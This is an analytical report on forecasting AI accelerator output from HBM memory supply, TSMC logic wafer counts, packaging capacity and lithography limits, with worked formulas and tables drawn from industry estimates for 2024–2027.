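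TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates HBM's share of both DRAM wafers and DRAM bits, which allows a check on HBM's wafer use per bit relative to other DRAM. If HBM takes a share *w* of the wafers and provides a share *b* of the bits, this ratio is (*w* ÷ *b*) ÷ ((1 − *w*) ÷ (1 − *b*)).

| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Wafer use per bit (other DRAM = 1) |
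|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

Rounding in the shares could move the ratios by about 0.2 either way, but none would be close to four. One likely reason is that "other DRAM" includes older products with fewer bits per wafer than DDR5. Some of the HBM in these years is also still HBM3E. For the industry as a whole through 2027, three looks like a better assumption than four.

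If the ratio rises from three to four while the output of an ordinary DRAM wafer stays the same, each HBM wafer yields 25% fewer gigabytes, and forecasts of HBM supply based on wafer counts fall by the same share.

In TrendForce's figures, HBM rises from 9% to 13% of all DRAM bits. That would increase HBM supply by 44% even if total DRAM output stayed flat, and TrendForce expects HBM shipments to grow 50–60% in 2027. Most of the new HBM would therefore come from wafers that could have made memory for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

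In principle, a forecaster could calculate the supply directly:

gigabytes = HBM wafers × working dies per wafer × gigabytes per die × stacking yield

Gigabytes per die is easy to find. The B200 has eight stacks of eight memory dies and holds 192 GB, so each die holds 3 GB. The other three numbers are mostly private. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* tracks suppliers' capacity for processing TSVs, which is the nearest equivalent to CoWoS wafers per month, but public estimates usually start from revenue.

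### Estimating supply from revenue

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* takes one supplier's HBM revenue and scales it up to the whole market:

global HBM revenue = supplier's HBM revenue ÷ supplier's market share

Epoch AI estimates SK Hynix's HBM revenue by multiplying its DRAM revenue by HBM's share of it, which SK Hynix put at about 30% in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Micron has sometimes reported its HBM revenue directly, including nearly $2 billion for the last quarter of its 2025 financial year. The market shares come from the research firm Counterpoint.

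An error in a supplier's market share changes the estimate of total HBM revenue more when the share is small. If Micron sold $2 billion of HBM and had 21% of the market, the total would be $9.5 billion. With a share of 19%, it would be $10.5 billion, or 11% more. The same two-point error for a supplier with 57% of the market would change the total by less than 4%. SK Hynix is therefore the safer starting point in this respect, although its HBM revenue is also an estimate.

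Using shares of revenue rather than shares of shipments is also important. Counterpoint expects SK Hynix to ship 47% of HBM in 2026, Samsung 32% and Micron 20% (권, 2026, *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*). A supplier that charges more than its competitors has a larger share of revenue than of gigabytes shipped.

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates rise from $2.5 billion at the start of 2024 to $11.2 billion at the end of 2025, with a dip in early 2025 after Chinese buyers had stocked up ahead of US export controls. They total $18.4 billion for 2024 and $35.1 billion for 2025. Micron has put the market at about $18 billion and $35 billion for those years, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. These figures are a good check on the yearly totals, though not a completely independent one, because Epoch AI also uses Micron's revenue in its quarterly estimates. They can't confirm how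 Epoch AI divides revenue between quarters, which it is less confident about.

Accelerator makers also hold some of the memory they buy in a quarter for later use. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of Nvidia's inventory to GPUs and assumes that about half of the GPU-related materials were HBM. This implies that Nvidia held roughly $1.4 billion of HBM not yet built into accelerators, equal to 13% of global HBM sales in the previous quarter.

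### From dollars to gigabytes

Dollar figures are convenient because companies report them, but they track volume only when prices are stable, and HBM prices have not been. Buyers had more bargaining power when negotiations over 2026 supply began in May 2025, and initial HBM3E prices were well below 2025 prices. Larger accelerator orders then pushed them back up (TrendForce, *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*, 2025). TrendForce expects the average HBM price to fall slightly in 2026 and surge in 2027. On this forecast, revenue growth understates growth in gigabytes in 2026 and greatly overstates it in 2027.

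Analysts usually quote HBM prices per gigabit (Gb), and eight gigabits make a gigabyte, so:

gigabytes = revenue ÷ (8 × price per gigabit)

권 reports TrendForce's average price as $1.74 per gigabit in 2026 and $3.84 in 2027, or about $14 and $31 per gigabyte. At those prices, revenue will grow 3.3- to 3.5-fold in 2027 if shipments grow 50–60%. A forecaster who mistook revenue growth for volume growth would expect more than twice as much memory as the industry will make.

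For 2025, $15 per gigabyte is a reasonable guess, since the average price was somewhat higher than in 2026. At that price, $35 billion bought 2.3 billion gigabytes.

A separate estimate for 2026 doesn't rely on prices. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% cut in shipments of consumer devices would free 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM, equal to about 7% of total DRAM demand and nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. That puts HBM demand at about 35 billion gigabits (4.4 billion gigabytes), or 9% of all DRAM, the same share as in TrendForce's forecast. At TrendForce's average price, it would cost about $61 billion. This is an estimate of demand, so actual output could be lower in a shortage.

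Dividing revenue by an average price can still misstate a customer's share of gigabytes when different customers buy different generations. TrendForce expects HBM3E to cost $2.30–2.50 per gigabit in 2027, HBM4 $3–5 and HBM4E more than $5. If one company bought half of the world's gigabytes, all of them HBM4 at $4 per gigabit, and everyone else bought HBM3E at $2.40, that company would account for 62.5% of revenue. Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia used 69% of HBM in 2025 is also a share of dollars, so Nvidia's share of gigabytes may have been different. A forecaster can avoid this problem by dividing each generation's revenue by its own price before adding up the gigabytes.

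### From gigabytes to accelerators

The number of accelerators equals the memory supply in gigabytes, multiplied by the packaging yield and divided by the gigabytes per accelerator. The supply includes only memory that has passed its tests and is of a kind that the accelerator's designer accepts. The next table applies a 97% packaging yield to one billion gigabytes and to the 4.4 billion estimated for 2026. Each row assumes that all the memory goes into one kind of chip.

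| Accelerator | Memory | From 1 billion GB | From 4.4 billion GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 12.1 million | 53 million |
| B200 | 192 GB | 5.1 million | 22 million |
| B300 | 288 GB | 3.4 million | 15 million |

The same amount of HBM can supply 3.6 times as many H100s as B300s. Between 2024 and 2025, the global HBM market roughly doubled in dollars, and Nvidia's HBM consumption nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion. A forecaster who assumed that memory per chip stayed at its 2024 level would have greatly overestimated the number of accelerators built from this memory.

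As with packaging, measuring computing power gives different results from counting chips. A billion gigabytes of memory supports 12.1 million H100e if it goes into H100s and about 12.6 million if it goes into B200s, at 2.5 H100e each, because the B200's memory and speed increased by similar proportions. The B300 performs 8-bit arithmetic at about the same speed as the B200 but has 50% more memory, so a billion gigabytes supports only 8.4 million H100e. Rubin has about as much memory as the B300 but is much faster, so each gigabyte supports more computing power than in the B300.

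In 2026, most of the growth in memory per chip comes from companies other than Nvidia. TrendForce expects custom AI chips, such as Google's and Amazon's, to go from 96 or 192 GB of memory each to 216 or 288 GB.

### Contracts and smaller stacks in 2027

Suppliers have already sold their 2027 HBM output. Samsung told investors that its HBM for the year was sold out at its target prices and that customers kept asking for more (권, 2026, *내년 HBM4 가격 두 배 전망⋯범용 D램·낸드는 고점*). SK Hynix has also agreed volumes and prices with its main customers (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*). SK Hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both shipments and revenue in the last quarter of 2026, and its new M15X fab to reach full capacity by the end of the year. Micron has said it can meet only about half to two-thirds of the demand from key customers.

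The companies say they are sold out but haven't published how many gigabytes these contracts cover, so forecasters still depend on analysts for volume. The two main estimates are close. According to 권, Bernstein forecasts that HBM shipments will grow about 50% by capacity in 2027, which is at the bottom of TrendForce's range.

Sources agree less about prices. Samsung's HBM4 contracts reportedly range from around $4 to the high $4s per gigabit, while some of SK Hynix's started lower and have risen to the low $3s. Neither company has confirmed these numbers. Bernstein expects $4–5, about double the 2026 price. At TrendForce's average prices, the 288 GB of memory in a B300 would cost about $4,000 in 2026 and $8,800 in 2027.

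Chip designers are responding by considering less memory per chip. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Chiam and colleagues work, had expected 1 terabyte per GPU for Rubin Ultra in SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*. By June 2026, TrendForce's figure was 384 GB, though some of this drop may reflect a smaller package with fewer logic dies. Since the third quarter, Nvidia has also been evaluating stacks with 8 layers instead of 12, and HBM4 instead of HBM4E. If Rubin Ultra has eight stacks, the four options work out as follows:

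| Option for Rubin Ultra | Memory per GPU | GPUs from 1 billion GB |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer HBM4E | 384 GB | 2.5 million |
| 12-layer HBM4 | 288 GB | 3.4 million |
| 8-layer HBM4E | 256 GB | 3.8 million |
| 8-layer HBM4 | 192 GB | 5.1 million |

The choice of how many layers to put in each HBM stack could double the number of Rubin Ultras that a given memory supply allows, a bigger effect than the 50–60% growth in HBM shipments. TrendForce said in August that Nvidia cared more about memory speed than about shipping more GPUs, which favours HBM4E but leaves the number of layers open. Since then, Samsung and SK Hynix have targeted the second quarter of 2027 for volume shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026). A forecast for 2027 should probably include at least one case with 8-layer stacks.

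*내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports that 8-layer memory will cost 10–20% more per unit of capacity than 12-layer memory, because each stack needs a base die however many layers it has. An 8-layer stack would therefore hold a third less memory than a 12-layer one but cost only 20–27% less. Supplying the same number of gigabytes would also take 50% more base dies. SK Hynix made its own base dies through HBM3E but has used TSMC's advanced logic process since HBM4, so shorter stacks would save DRAM partly by using more of TSMC's logic capacity.

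## Logic wafers: from fab revenue to working dies

TSMC publishes more about its logic wafers than about its packaging lines, but it does not publish the wafer count for each process node. Analysts work out that count from revenue, then use die size and yield to convert wafers into chips. They also need to know which node each chip uses, which became much more important in 2026, when most new accelerators moved to N3.

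### From revenue to wafers

TSMC (2026) reported revenue of $33.73 billion for the last quarter of 2025 and said that 3 nm chips (the N3 family) brought in 28% of its wafer revenue. Wafer revenue is smaller than total revenue, because TSMC also earns money from packaging and other services. Epoch AI puts N3 revenue for the quarter at $8.01 billion, which implies that wafers brought in about 85% of the total. It then assumes an average price of $20,000 per wafer:

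wafers = node revenue ÷ price per wafer = $8.01 billion ÷ $20,000 ≈ 400,000

Using 28% of total revenue instead would give 472,000 wafers, which is 18% too many. Epoch AI divides TSMC's wafer count by the company's share of advanced capacity, about 90%, to get a worldwide figure of 445,000. A forecast for a chip designed for TSMC should use the TSMC count, because that chip can't be made on Samsung's or Intel's wafers.

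The weak point is the price, which TSMC doesn't publish. Epoch AI's range of $17,000–22,000 would allow anything from 364,000 to 471,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis has its own counts of N3 wafers, and they are lower in every quarter of 2025:

| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI's count | SemiAnalysis's count | Price at which they would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
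| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |

Epoch AI's total for the year is 8% higher. Epoch AI suggests this may be because it assumes a fixed price of $20,000 per wafer. The real average changes from quarter to quarter, because TSMC sells several versions of N3 and different customers pay different prices. When the average is above $20,000, the method overestimates the number of wafers.

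That error grows when TSMC raises its prices. In June, TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) put N3 capacity at 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter. The next table estimates TSMC's revenue by node around that time, assuming that wafers still account for 85% of the total. The second-quarter shares come from StorageNewsletter's *TSMC*, and the third-quarter shares come from 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call.

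| Quarter | N2 | N3 | N5 family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | – | 28% ($8.0 billion) | 35% ($10.1 billion) |
| Second, 2026 | 3% ($1.0 billion) | 30% ($10.2 billion) | 33% ($11.3 billion) |
| Third, 2026 | 8% ($3.2 billion) | 33% ($13.1 billion) | 28% ($11.1 billion) |

At $20,000 a wafer, N3 revenue in the second quarter of 2026 works out to 170,000 wafers a month, which fits the reported capacity well. The same price gives 218,000 a month in the third quarter, but TSMC is unlikely to have added that much capacity in three months. If prices had already risen by 15%, to $23,000, the third-quarter figure would be 190,000 a month, which is much more plausible.

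Revenue growth is misleading for the same reason. TSMC's dollar revenue grew 36% in 2025, but its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) shows that wafer shipments grew only 16%, from 12.9 million to 15.0 million. Much of the extra revenue came from selling more expensive wafers.

The shipment total also gives a rough check on the counts by node. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 3.96 million 300 mm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for N3 and N5 add up to 976,000, about a quarter of the wafers, but the two nodes brought in 63% of wafer revenue. Applying N3's 28% revenue share to the shipment total would therefore give 1.1 million N3 wafers, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate.

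### From wafers to accelerators

The formula for logic introduced earlier can be written as:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

"Chips" here means finished accelerators, so the same number of dies makes half as many two-die Blackwells as H100s.

Geometry determines how many dies fit on a wafer, as it does for packages. If the H100's die is 26 mm wide and 31.3 mm long, the wafer's usable circle, 294 mm in diameter, holds 67 dies in rows of 3, 7, 9, 9, 11, 9, 9, 7 and 3.

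When only the area of a die is known, a common approximation is:

dies per wafer ≈ π*d*² ÷ 4*S* − π*d* ÷ √(2*S*)

Here *d* is the diameter of the usable circle and *S* is the area of the die. The first term divides the circle's area by the die's. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim, assuming that one is lost for each stretch of circumference as long as a die's diagonal. For the H100 the formula gives 60 dies, about 10% fewer than the best layout.

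Yield depends on how many defects land on each die. The simplest model assumes that defects fall at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre. A die of area *A* then has *A* × *D* defects on average, and the chance that it has none is:

yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

Doubling a die's area squares the yield, since both halves have to be free of defects. If 72% of small dies work, only 52% of dies twice the size will (0.72 × 0.72).

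TSMC doesn't publish defect densities for these nodes. The next table uses 0.08 defects per square centimetre because it roughly reproduces Epoch AI's range of 50–85% for yields at advanced nodes. The table compares the H100's die with dies half and a quarter of its size.

| Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies | Working sets equal to one H100 die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 814 mm² | 67 | 52% | 35 | 35 |
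| 407 mm² | 142 | 72% | 103 | 51 |
| 203 mm² | 298 | 85% | 253 | 63 |

Splitting the same design into four smaller dies would give 80% more working silicon per wafer. Designers still make very large dies, partly because signals travel faster and use less energy within a die than between dies, and partly because joining more dies adds packaging work.

The model is probably too pessimistic about large dies. Real defects tend to cluster, so a few dies have several and more of the others have none. Designers also make damaged dies usable by switching off the faulty parts. Nvidia, for example, sells the H100 with 132 of the die's 144 processing blocks turned on, so a die with a few bad blocks can still go into a product. The yield in the formula should therefore be the share of dies that the designer can sell, which can be well above the share with no defects.

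With the numbers above and a packaging yield of 97%, 100,000 wafers would make 3.4 million H100s, or 1.7 million accelerators with two dies of that size, about 17 per wafer.

Chiam and colleagues get far fewer for Nvidia's Rubin, which also has two large compute dies, estimating that about 109,000 N3 wafers could make 0.7 million Rubins, or about 6 per wafer. Die yield would have to be around 20% to explain the difference on its own. Much of the gap more likely comes from other N3 chips that a Rubin system needs, such as its CPUs and network switches, with lower yields on the newer node adding to it. A forecaster who counts only the compute dies could therefore expect more than twice as many Rubins as the wafers allow. Chiam and colleagues estimate that the same wafers could instead make about 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7, or 14 per wafer.

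### Why capacity has to be counted by node

A chip is designed for a specific node. An N5 production line can't make a chip designed for N3, because the two nodes' transistors and wiring have different dimensions. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that designing a product for an advanced node takes two to three years and increasing production takes another one or two. An unused N5 line therefore can't relieve a shortage of N3 wafers next year, although a total for "leading-edge capacity" would include that line.

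Chip companies can partly work around this in two ways. A designer can keep selling an older product. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells, which use the N5 family, than Rubins in 2026. TSMC can also convert N5 equipment to make N3 wafers, as it has been doing in Taiwan. A forecast that adds the converted capacity to N3 has to subtract it from N5.

Falling revenue shares don't show how far this conversion has gone. N5's share of wafer revenue dropped from 35% to 28% between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, but by the estimates above, its revenue rose from $10.1 billion to $11.1 billion. Its share fell because N3 and N2 revenue grew faster.

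### How AI came to dominate N3

Epoch AI has published two estimates of the share of advanced logic output that the four largest Western designers used in 2025. The 12% figure given earlier assumes that fabs make the logic dies 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, while the other estimate, about 10%, assumes 10 weeks. Assuming a longer delay means comparing the chips with output from an earlier period, when total supply was smaller, which explains at least part of the difference. Under both estimates, phones and PCs used far more wafers than accelerators did. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than the four designers combined.

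TSMC's own figures suggest that AI's share may have been larger. TSMC said that AI accelerators accounted for a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue. At 18%, that would be $22 billion, but Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used only $15.3 billion of logic and packaging. The difference may come from other designers, from higher prices than Epoch AI assumes, or from chips that TSMC counts as accelerators and Epoch AI doesn't. If the whole difference paid for N3 and N5 wafers, AI's share of TSMC's revenue from those nodes would be a little over 20%.

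Chiam and colleagues modelled AI as taking just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They count CPUs and networking chips for AI servers as well as accelerators, and divide by N3 wafers alone. Epoch AI counts only accelerators from four designers and divides by all 3–5 nm wafers in the world, so the fivefold difference between the two estimates does not mean that AI's share of logic wafers grew that much in a year.

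Epoch AI estimates that N3 supplied 37% of all 3–5 nm wafers in 2025. If that proportion still held, 60% of N3 would be 22% of the combined total, and the many AI chips still made on N5 would add to that. So AI's share of advanced logic rose a lot, but much of the jump from 12% to 60% comes from changing the denominator from all 3–5 nm wafers to N3 alone.

The real part of the change came from several companies moving to N3 at about the same time. Nvidia moved from the N5 family for Blackwell to N3 for Rubin, and Amazon moved to N3 with Trainium3. Google's TPU v7 was already on N3 in 2025, and Google greatly increased its volume in 2026. AMD had moved earlier, and its MI400 uses N2 for the compute dies and N3 for other parts of the package. Nvidia's Vera CPU and newest switches also use N3.

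At the growth rates used earlier, AI would need every logic wafer after about one year if it started from a 60% share, compared with more than four years if it started from 12%. That limit would come sooner than the one Dean forecast, which was after 2027. The N3 calculation is rough, because TSMC is adding capacity faster than the assumed 15% a year and phone makers are moving to N2. But it shows why an average over all advanced nodes can hide a shortage.

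### New capacity on N3 and N2

*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that N3, N2 and packaging were still in short supply, and that Amazon had obtained more N3 capacity. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its N3 lines at more than 100% of their official capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some manufacturing steps to other fabs. A forecaster who treats official capacity as a hard maximum would miss these extra wafers.

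TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for N3. According to 张, it plans to start volume production at four more N3 fabs:

- one in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027
- one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027
- a second in Tainan in the first half of 2028
- one in Japan in 2028

These dates mark the start of production, and a new fab takes time to reach full output. By Epoch AI's figure, an accelerator is then sold 10 weeks after its logic wafer is finished. The Arizona fab will therefore add very few accelerators to 2027 sales, and the last two fabs will affect sales mostly in 2029.

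TSMC also expects its N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. This will increase the supply of AI chips directly when accelerators use N2, as AMD's MI400 does, and indirectly when phone chips move to N2 and free N3 wafers for other chips. TSMC says N2 needs substantially more investment than N3 per thousand wafers of monthly capacity, so a forecast that converts TSMC's spending into wafers at N3's cost will overestimate N2 output.

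### Lithography machines as a later limit

Until about 2028, the main obstacle to adding N3 wafers is a lack of finished cleanrooms. After that, the limit may be the supply of ASML's EUV machines. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argued this in a March 2026 interview and estimated that the machines would limit AI computing to about 200 gigawatts of power in 2030.

The calculation behind such a ceiling starts with how many wafers the machines can process:

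wafers per year = machines × wafer passes per hour × hours per year ÷ EUV passes per wafer

A wafer passes through an EUV machine one or more times for each layer that needs EUV. Patel assumed that each machine handles 75 passes an hour. A commenter in a SemiWiki forum thread on Chiam and colleagues' article pointed out that ASML rates its recent machines at roughly 165 to 220 an hour, and calculated that the ceiling could be 400–500 gigawatts instead.

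Suppose each wafer needs 20 EUV passes. At 75 passes an hour, one machine could support about 2,700 wafers a month, and a fab would need 62 machines to make 170,000 a month. At 165 passes an hour with no interruptions, 28 machines would be enough.

Fabs probably run closer to the lower speed. ASML's ratings assume a fairly low dose of light, and a fab that needs a higher dose has to expose each wafer for longer. Machines also stop for maintenance. But these effects may not explain the whole gap, and the ceiling is too uncertain to use as a firm limit because it could double depending on one unpublished number.

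The number of machines is uncertain too. The same commenter guessed that ASML might ship 100 or more around 2030, and memory makers will want some of them for DRAM. TSMC already says equipment supply is tight. It doesn't plan to use High-NA EUV, the next type of machine, until 2030, so its growth before then depends on how many current machines it can get and how many wafers each one can process.

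## Which input limits output, and how analysts tell

Once a forecaster has the packaging, memory and logic limits, the smallest of them sets the number of accelerators:

accelerators = min(packaging limit, memory limit, logic limit)

Suppose in one quarter there is enough packaging for 1.2 million accelerators, enough memory for 1.0 million and enough logic for 1.5 million. The industry can finish 1.0 million. If TSMC increases packaging by 20%, the packaging limit rises to 1.44 million, but output stays at 1.0 million. If the memory makers increase supply by 20% instead, output rises to 1.2 million, where packaging becomes a limit too.

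Adding up the output allowed by the scarcest input in each quarter can undercount the total, because memory and logic dies left over from one quarter can be used in the next. Unused packaging capacity can't be carried over. If packaging allows 1.0 million accelerators in one quarter and 1.4 million in the next, while memory allows 1.2 million and then 1.0 million, the quarterly minimums add up to 2.0 million. But the memory left over from the first quarter is enough for another 0.2 million accelerators in the second, so the total is 2.2 million.

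The choice of product can also change which input is scarce. By the earlier estimates, the industry had about 2.3 billion GB of HBM and 645,000 packaging wafers in 2025, or roughly 3,600 GB per wafer. A packaging wafer of B200s needs 3,072 GB (16 packages of 192 GB), so packaging would have run out first if every accelerator had been a B200. With only B300s, which need 4,608 GB per wafer, memory would have run out first. Nvidia could therefore have moved the bottleneck from packaging to memory by switching from B200s to B300s, and by the last quarter of 2025 the B300 made up 63% of its unit sales.

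### Epoch AI's component model

The most detailed public attempt to measure how much of each input AI uses is Epoch AI's model of chip components. It covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025, in five steps:

1. Estimate how many of each accelerator the four companies sold in each quarter.
2. Shift those sales back to when the chips used each input, about 10 weeks earlier for logic and 8 weeks earlier for packaging and memory.
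3. Add chips and parts that used up supply but did not appear in sales, such as those still in inventory.
4. Convert the chips into logic wafers, packaging wafers and dollars of HBM.
5. Divide by the total supply of each input in that quarter.

For example, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received 335,000 Trainium2 chips in the last quarter of 2025 and projects 390,000 for the next quarter. With an 8-week lag between packaging and delivery, it assumes that a third of each quarter's chips are packaged in that quarter and two-thirds in the one before. TSMC therefore packaged 112,000 chips for delivery in the last quarter of 2025 and 260,000 for the next, or 372,000 in total, during that last quarter. At about 26 working packages per wafer, those chips needed 14,300 wafers, about 7% of TSMC's supply.

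Most of that total depends on a projection for early 2026 that could be 30% too high or too low. Epoch AI has the same problem with Nvidia, but instead uses the $21.4 billion of inventory that Nvidia reported in January 2026. It takes the GPU share of the finished and unfinished chips and divides its value by what each chip costs to make. It also has to guess how many of the unfinished chips had already reached packaging, and assumes 70%.

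AMD's reported sales for early 2026 already include most of its unfinished chips, so adding those chips separately would count them twice. Epoch AI adds only AMD's finished chips that were still unsold in March 2026 and some memory bought ahead of production.

Step 3 also includes chips that export controls stopped Nvidia from selling to China. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s in 2025, which Epoch AI converts into 600,000–700,000 units. Separate reports gave the same range, which supports Epoch AI's estimate of what an H20 costs to make. These chips used wafers, packaging and memory whether or not anyone ran them.

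### What the shares show

The next table gives the four designers' combined share of each input. Epoch AI's text has no HBM figure for the second quarter of 2025, so the table uses the share needed to match Epoch AI's total for the year.

| Quarter | Share of TSMC's packaging capacity | Share of HBM supply by value |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First, 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Second, 2025 | 83% | about 80% |
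| Third, 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 84% | 97% |

In the earlier quarters of 2024, the HBM share was between 64% and 68%. Epoch AI concludes that packaging was the tightest input around the start of 2025 but eased as TSMC expanded, and that memory became extremely tight in the second half of 2025.

This is probably right, but the two columns measure different things. The packaging figure divides use by capacity, so a low number could mean that machines stood idle. The HBM figure divides by what memory makers sold, so it can't show whether memory lines stood idle. Its rise from 64% to 97% means that the four designers took over nearly all the HBM that others had been buying. After that, they could get more only if memory makers produced more.

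The 97% also includes memory that had not yet gone into chips. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia bought 70% of its $1.4 billion stock of unused HBM in the last quarter of 2025, which comes to $1.0 billion, or 9% of the quarter's supply. Production therefore used closer to 88%. Nvidia may have needed the extra memory for the larger volumes it planned to build in early 2026, but it had enough for every chip it could package that quarter.

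Epoch AI also counts all of Nvidia's unfinished chips towards the last quarter of 2025, although the inventory date is almost four weeks into January. If $1.1 billion of the HBM in those chips belonged to January instead, the 97% would fall by another 10 percentage points.

The 99% figure for packaging has a different weakness. Epoch AI runs its model thousands of times with different plausible values for each uncertain number, and in a meaningful share of those runs the four designers used more packaging capacity in early 2025 than existed. Since that is impossible, either capacity was higher than estimated or some of the packaging took place in another quarter. Packaging capacity was very likely close to fully used, but these estimates are too uncertain to support a figure as precise as 99%.

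### The "Other" residual

A row called "Other" records the supply that the four designers did not use. It can include spare capacity, but Epoch AI's *FAQ* also lists purchases by other companies, stocks held by suppliers and partners, and errors in the estimates.

A large "Other" share can make HBM seem more available than it is. In the last quarter of 2024, Chinese companies bought heavily before US export controls on HBM took effect at the end of December. Their purchases were counted under "Other", which rose to 36% of the world's supply, or about $2.65 billion. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone shipped Chinese companies about 7 million stacks in December. If most were 16 GB stacks at $12–15 per gigabyte, they cost $1.3–1.7 billion, at least half of the "Other" total. By the next quarter, "Other" had dropped to about $940 million.

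So the residual can reveal a large purchase that the model doesn't track. Analysts would still have needed the news reports to identify the buyer, and the residual can't show whether Nvidia could have used the same memory. The Chinese purchases were probably HBM2E, an older generation that the H200 and Blackwell don't use.

The residual is also a small difference between two large numbers, so small errors change it a lot. Epoch AI attributes 90% of 2025 HBM to the four designers, while TrendForce's shares for the same companies, which Epoch AI quotes as a check, add up to 95%. The residual is therefore 10% by one estimate and 5% by the other, even though the two sources nearly agree on Nvidia's share (69% and 68%).

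Yearly residuals are more reliable. In Epoch AI's simulations for all of 2025, the four designers' packaging use almost never exceeded supply, and their HBM use did so about 5% of the time. So the leftover supply was probably real, though nobody can say exactly where it went.

### Two versions of the same estimate

Epoch AI's two figures for AI's share of advanced logic come from the detailed model and from a shorter analysis of 2025 that Epoch AI also published. The two versions differ in other ways as well:

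| | Shorter analysis | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Logic lag | 16 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Packaging and memory lag | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Unfinished chips assumed to have reached packaging | 50% | 70% |
| Share of packaging | over 90% | 87% |
| Share of HBM | over 90% | about 90% |
| Share of advanced logic | about 12% | about 10% |

Much of the difference in packaging comes from the period covered. The packaging lag is the same in both, so it doesn't contribute. The detailed model covers packaging done in calendar 2025, while the shorter analysis covers chips for 2025, which went through packaging from about November 2024. The shorter analysis therefore includes the last two months of 2024, when lines were almost full, and leaves out the last two months of 2025, when they had more slack. Applying the detailed model's quarterly shares to November 2024–October 2025 gives 89%, which closes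 most of the gap with the shorter analysis's "over 90%".

The assumed share of unfinished chips that have reached packaging affects the estimate of logic dies more than the estimate of chips with memory. A chip that has reached packaging contains expensive memory, while one that hasn't is only a logic die, and logic was about 13% of the four designers' component spending. Chips that have reached packaging therefore account for most of the dollar value of unfinished inventory, whether their share is 50% or 70%. In the shorter analysis's method, raising the share from 50% to 70% increases the estimate of chips with memory by only 7%, but it cuts the total number of unfinished chips, and therefore of logic dies, by almost a quarter. This may explain some of the drop from 12% to 10%.

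The *FAQ* adds a third logic lag of 12 weeks and puts the HBM residual for late 2024 at 38% instead of 36%. None of these differences changes the ranking for 2025. A forecaster who combines figures from different versions could still mistake a change in method for a change in the market.

### Why high use is not enough

A high share of use is consistent with an input limiting output but doesn't prove it. A supplier may have built just enough of one input to match another, so that both are fully used but only one limits production. A buyer may also be stockpiling the input. Low use doesn't prove that an input isn't the limit. The four designers used only a tenth of advanced logic in 2025, but if phone makers hold contracts for the rest, the designers can't simply take it.

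Even TSMC's own account may not match estimates of packaging use. Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a Taiwanese investment site's record of TSMC's October 2025 earnings call, summarises management as describing both wafer and packaging capacity for AI as very tight, while Epoch AI puts packaging use at 84–86% around that time. One explanation is that packaging lines aren't all interchangeable, so an average of 85% could include one process that was full and another that wasn't. In mid-2025, according to industry reports that Epoch AI cites, unused stock built up for CoWoS-S while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, remained tight.

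Analysts therefore also look at prices, queues and stocks. In a free market, the price of the scarcest input should rise most. HBM prices seem to fit this pattern, as the average is expected to more than double in 2027. But memory makers can use the same factories for ordinary DRAM, and by March 2026 profit margins on ordinary memory had caught up with those on HBM contracts, according to Chiam and colleagues. So part of the increase in HBM prices may reflect a general memory shortage.

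TSMC's prices are even harder to interpret. In *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei said that the company doesn't suddenly raise prices, because customers couldn't survive an increase of four or five times. TSMC allocates scarce capacity largely by negotiation, so its prices can rise modestly even when the shortage is severe. Comparing them with HBM prices therefore won't show which input is scarcer.

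Chiam and colleagues found that rental prices for finished GPUs were still rising in March 2026, even for GPUs of the H100's generation, which were by then almost two generations old. This is good evidence that the world was short of accelerators, but it doesn't show which input was limiting supply.

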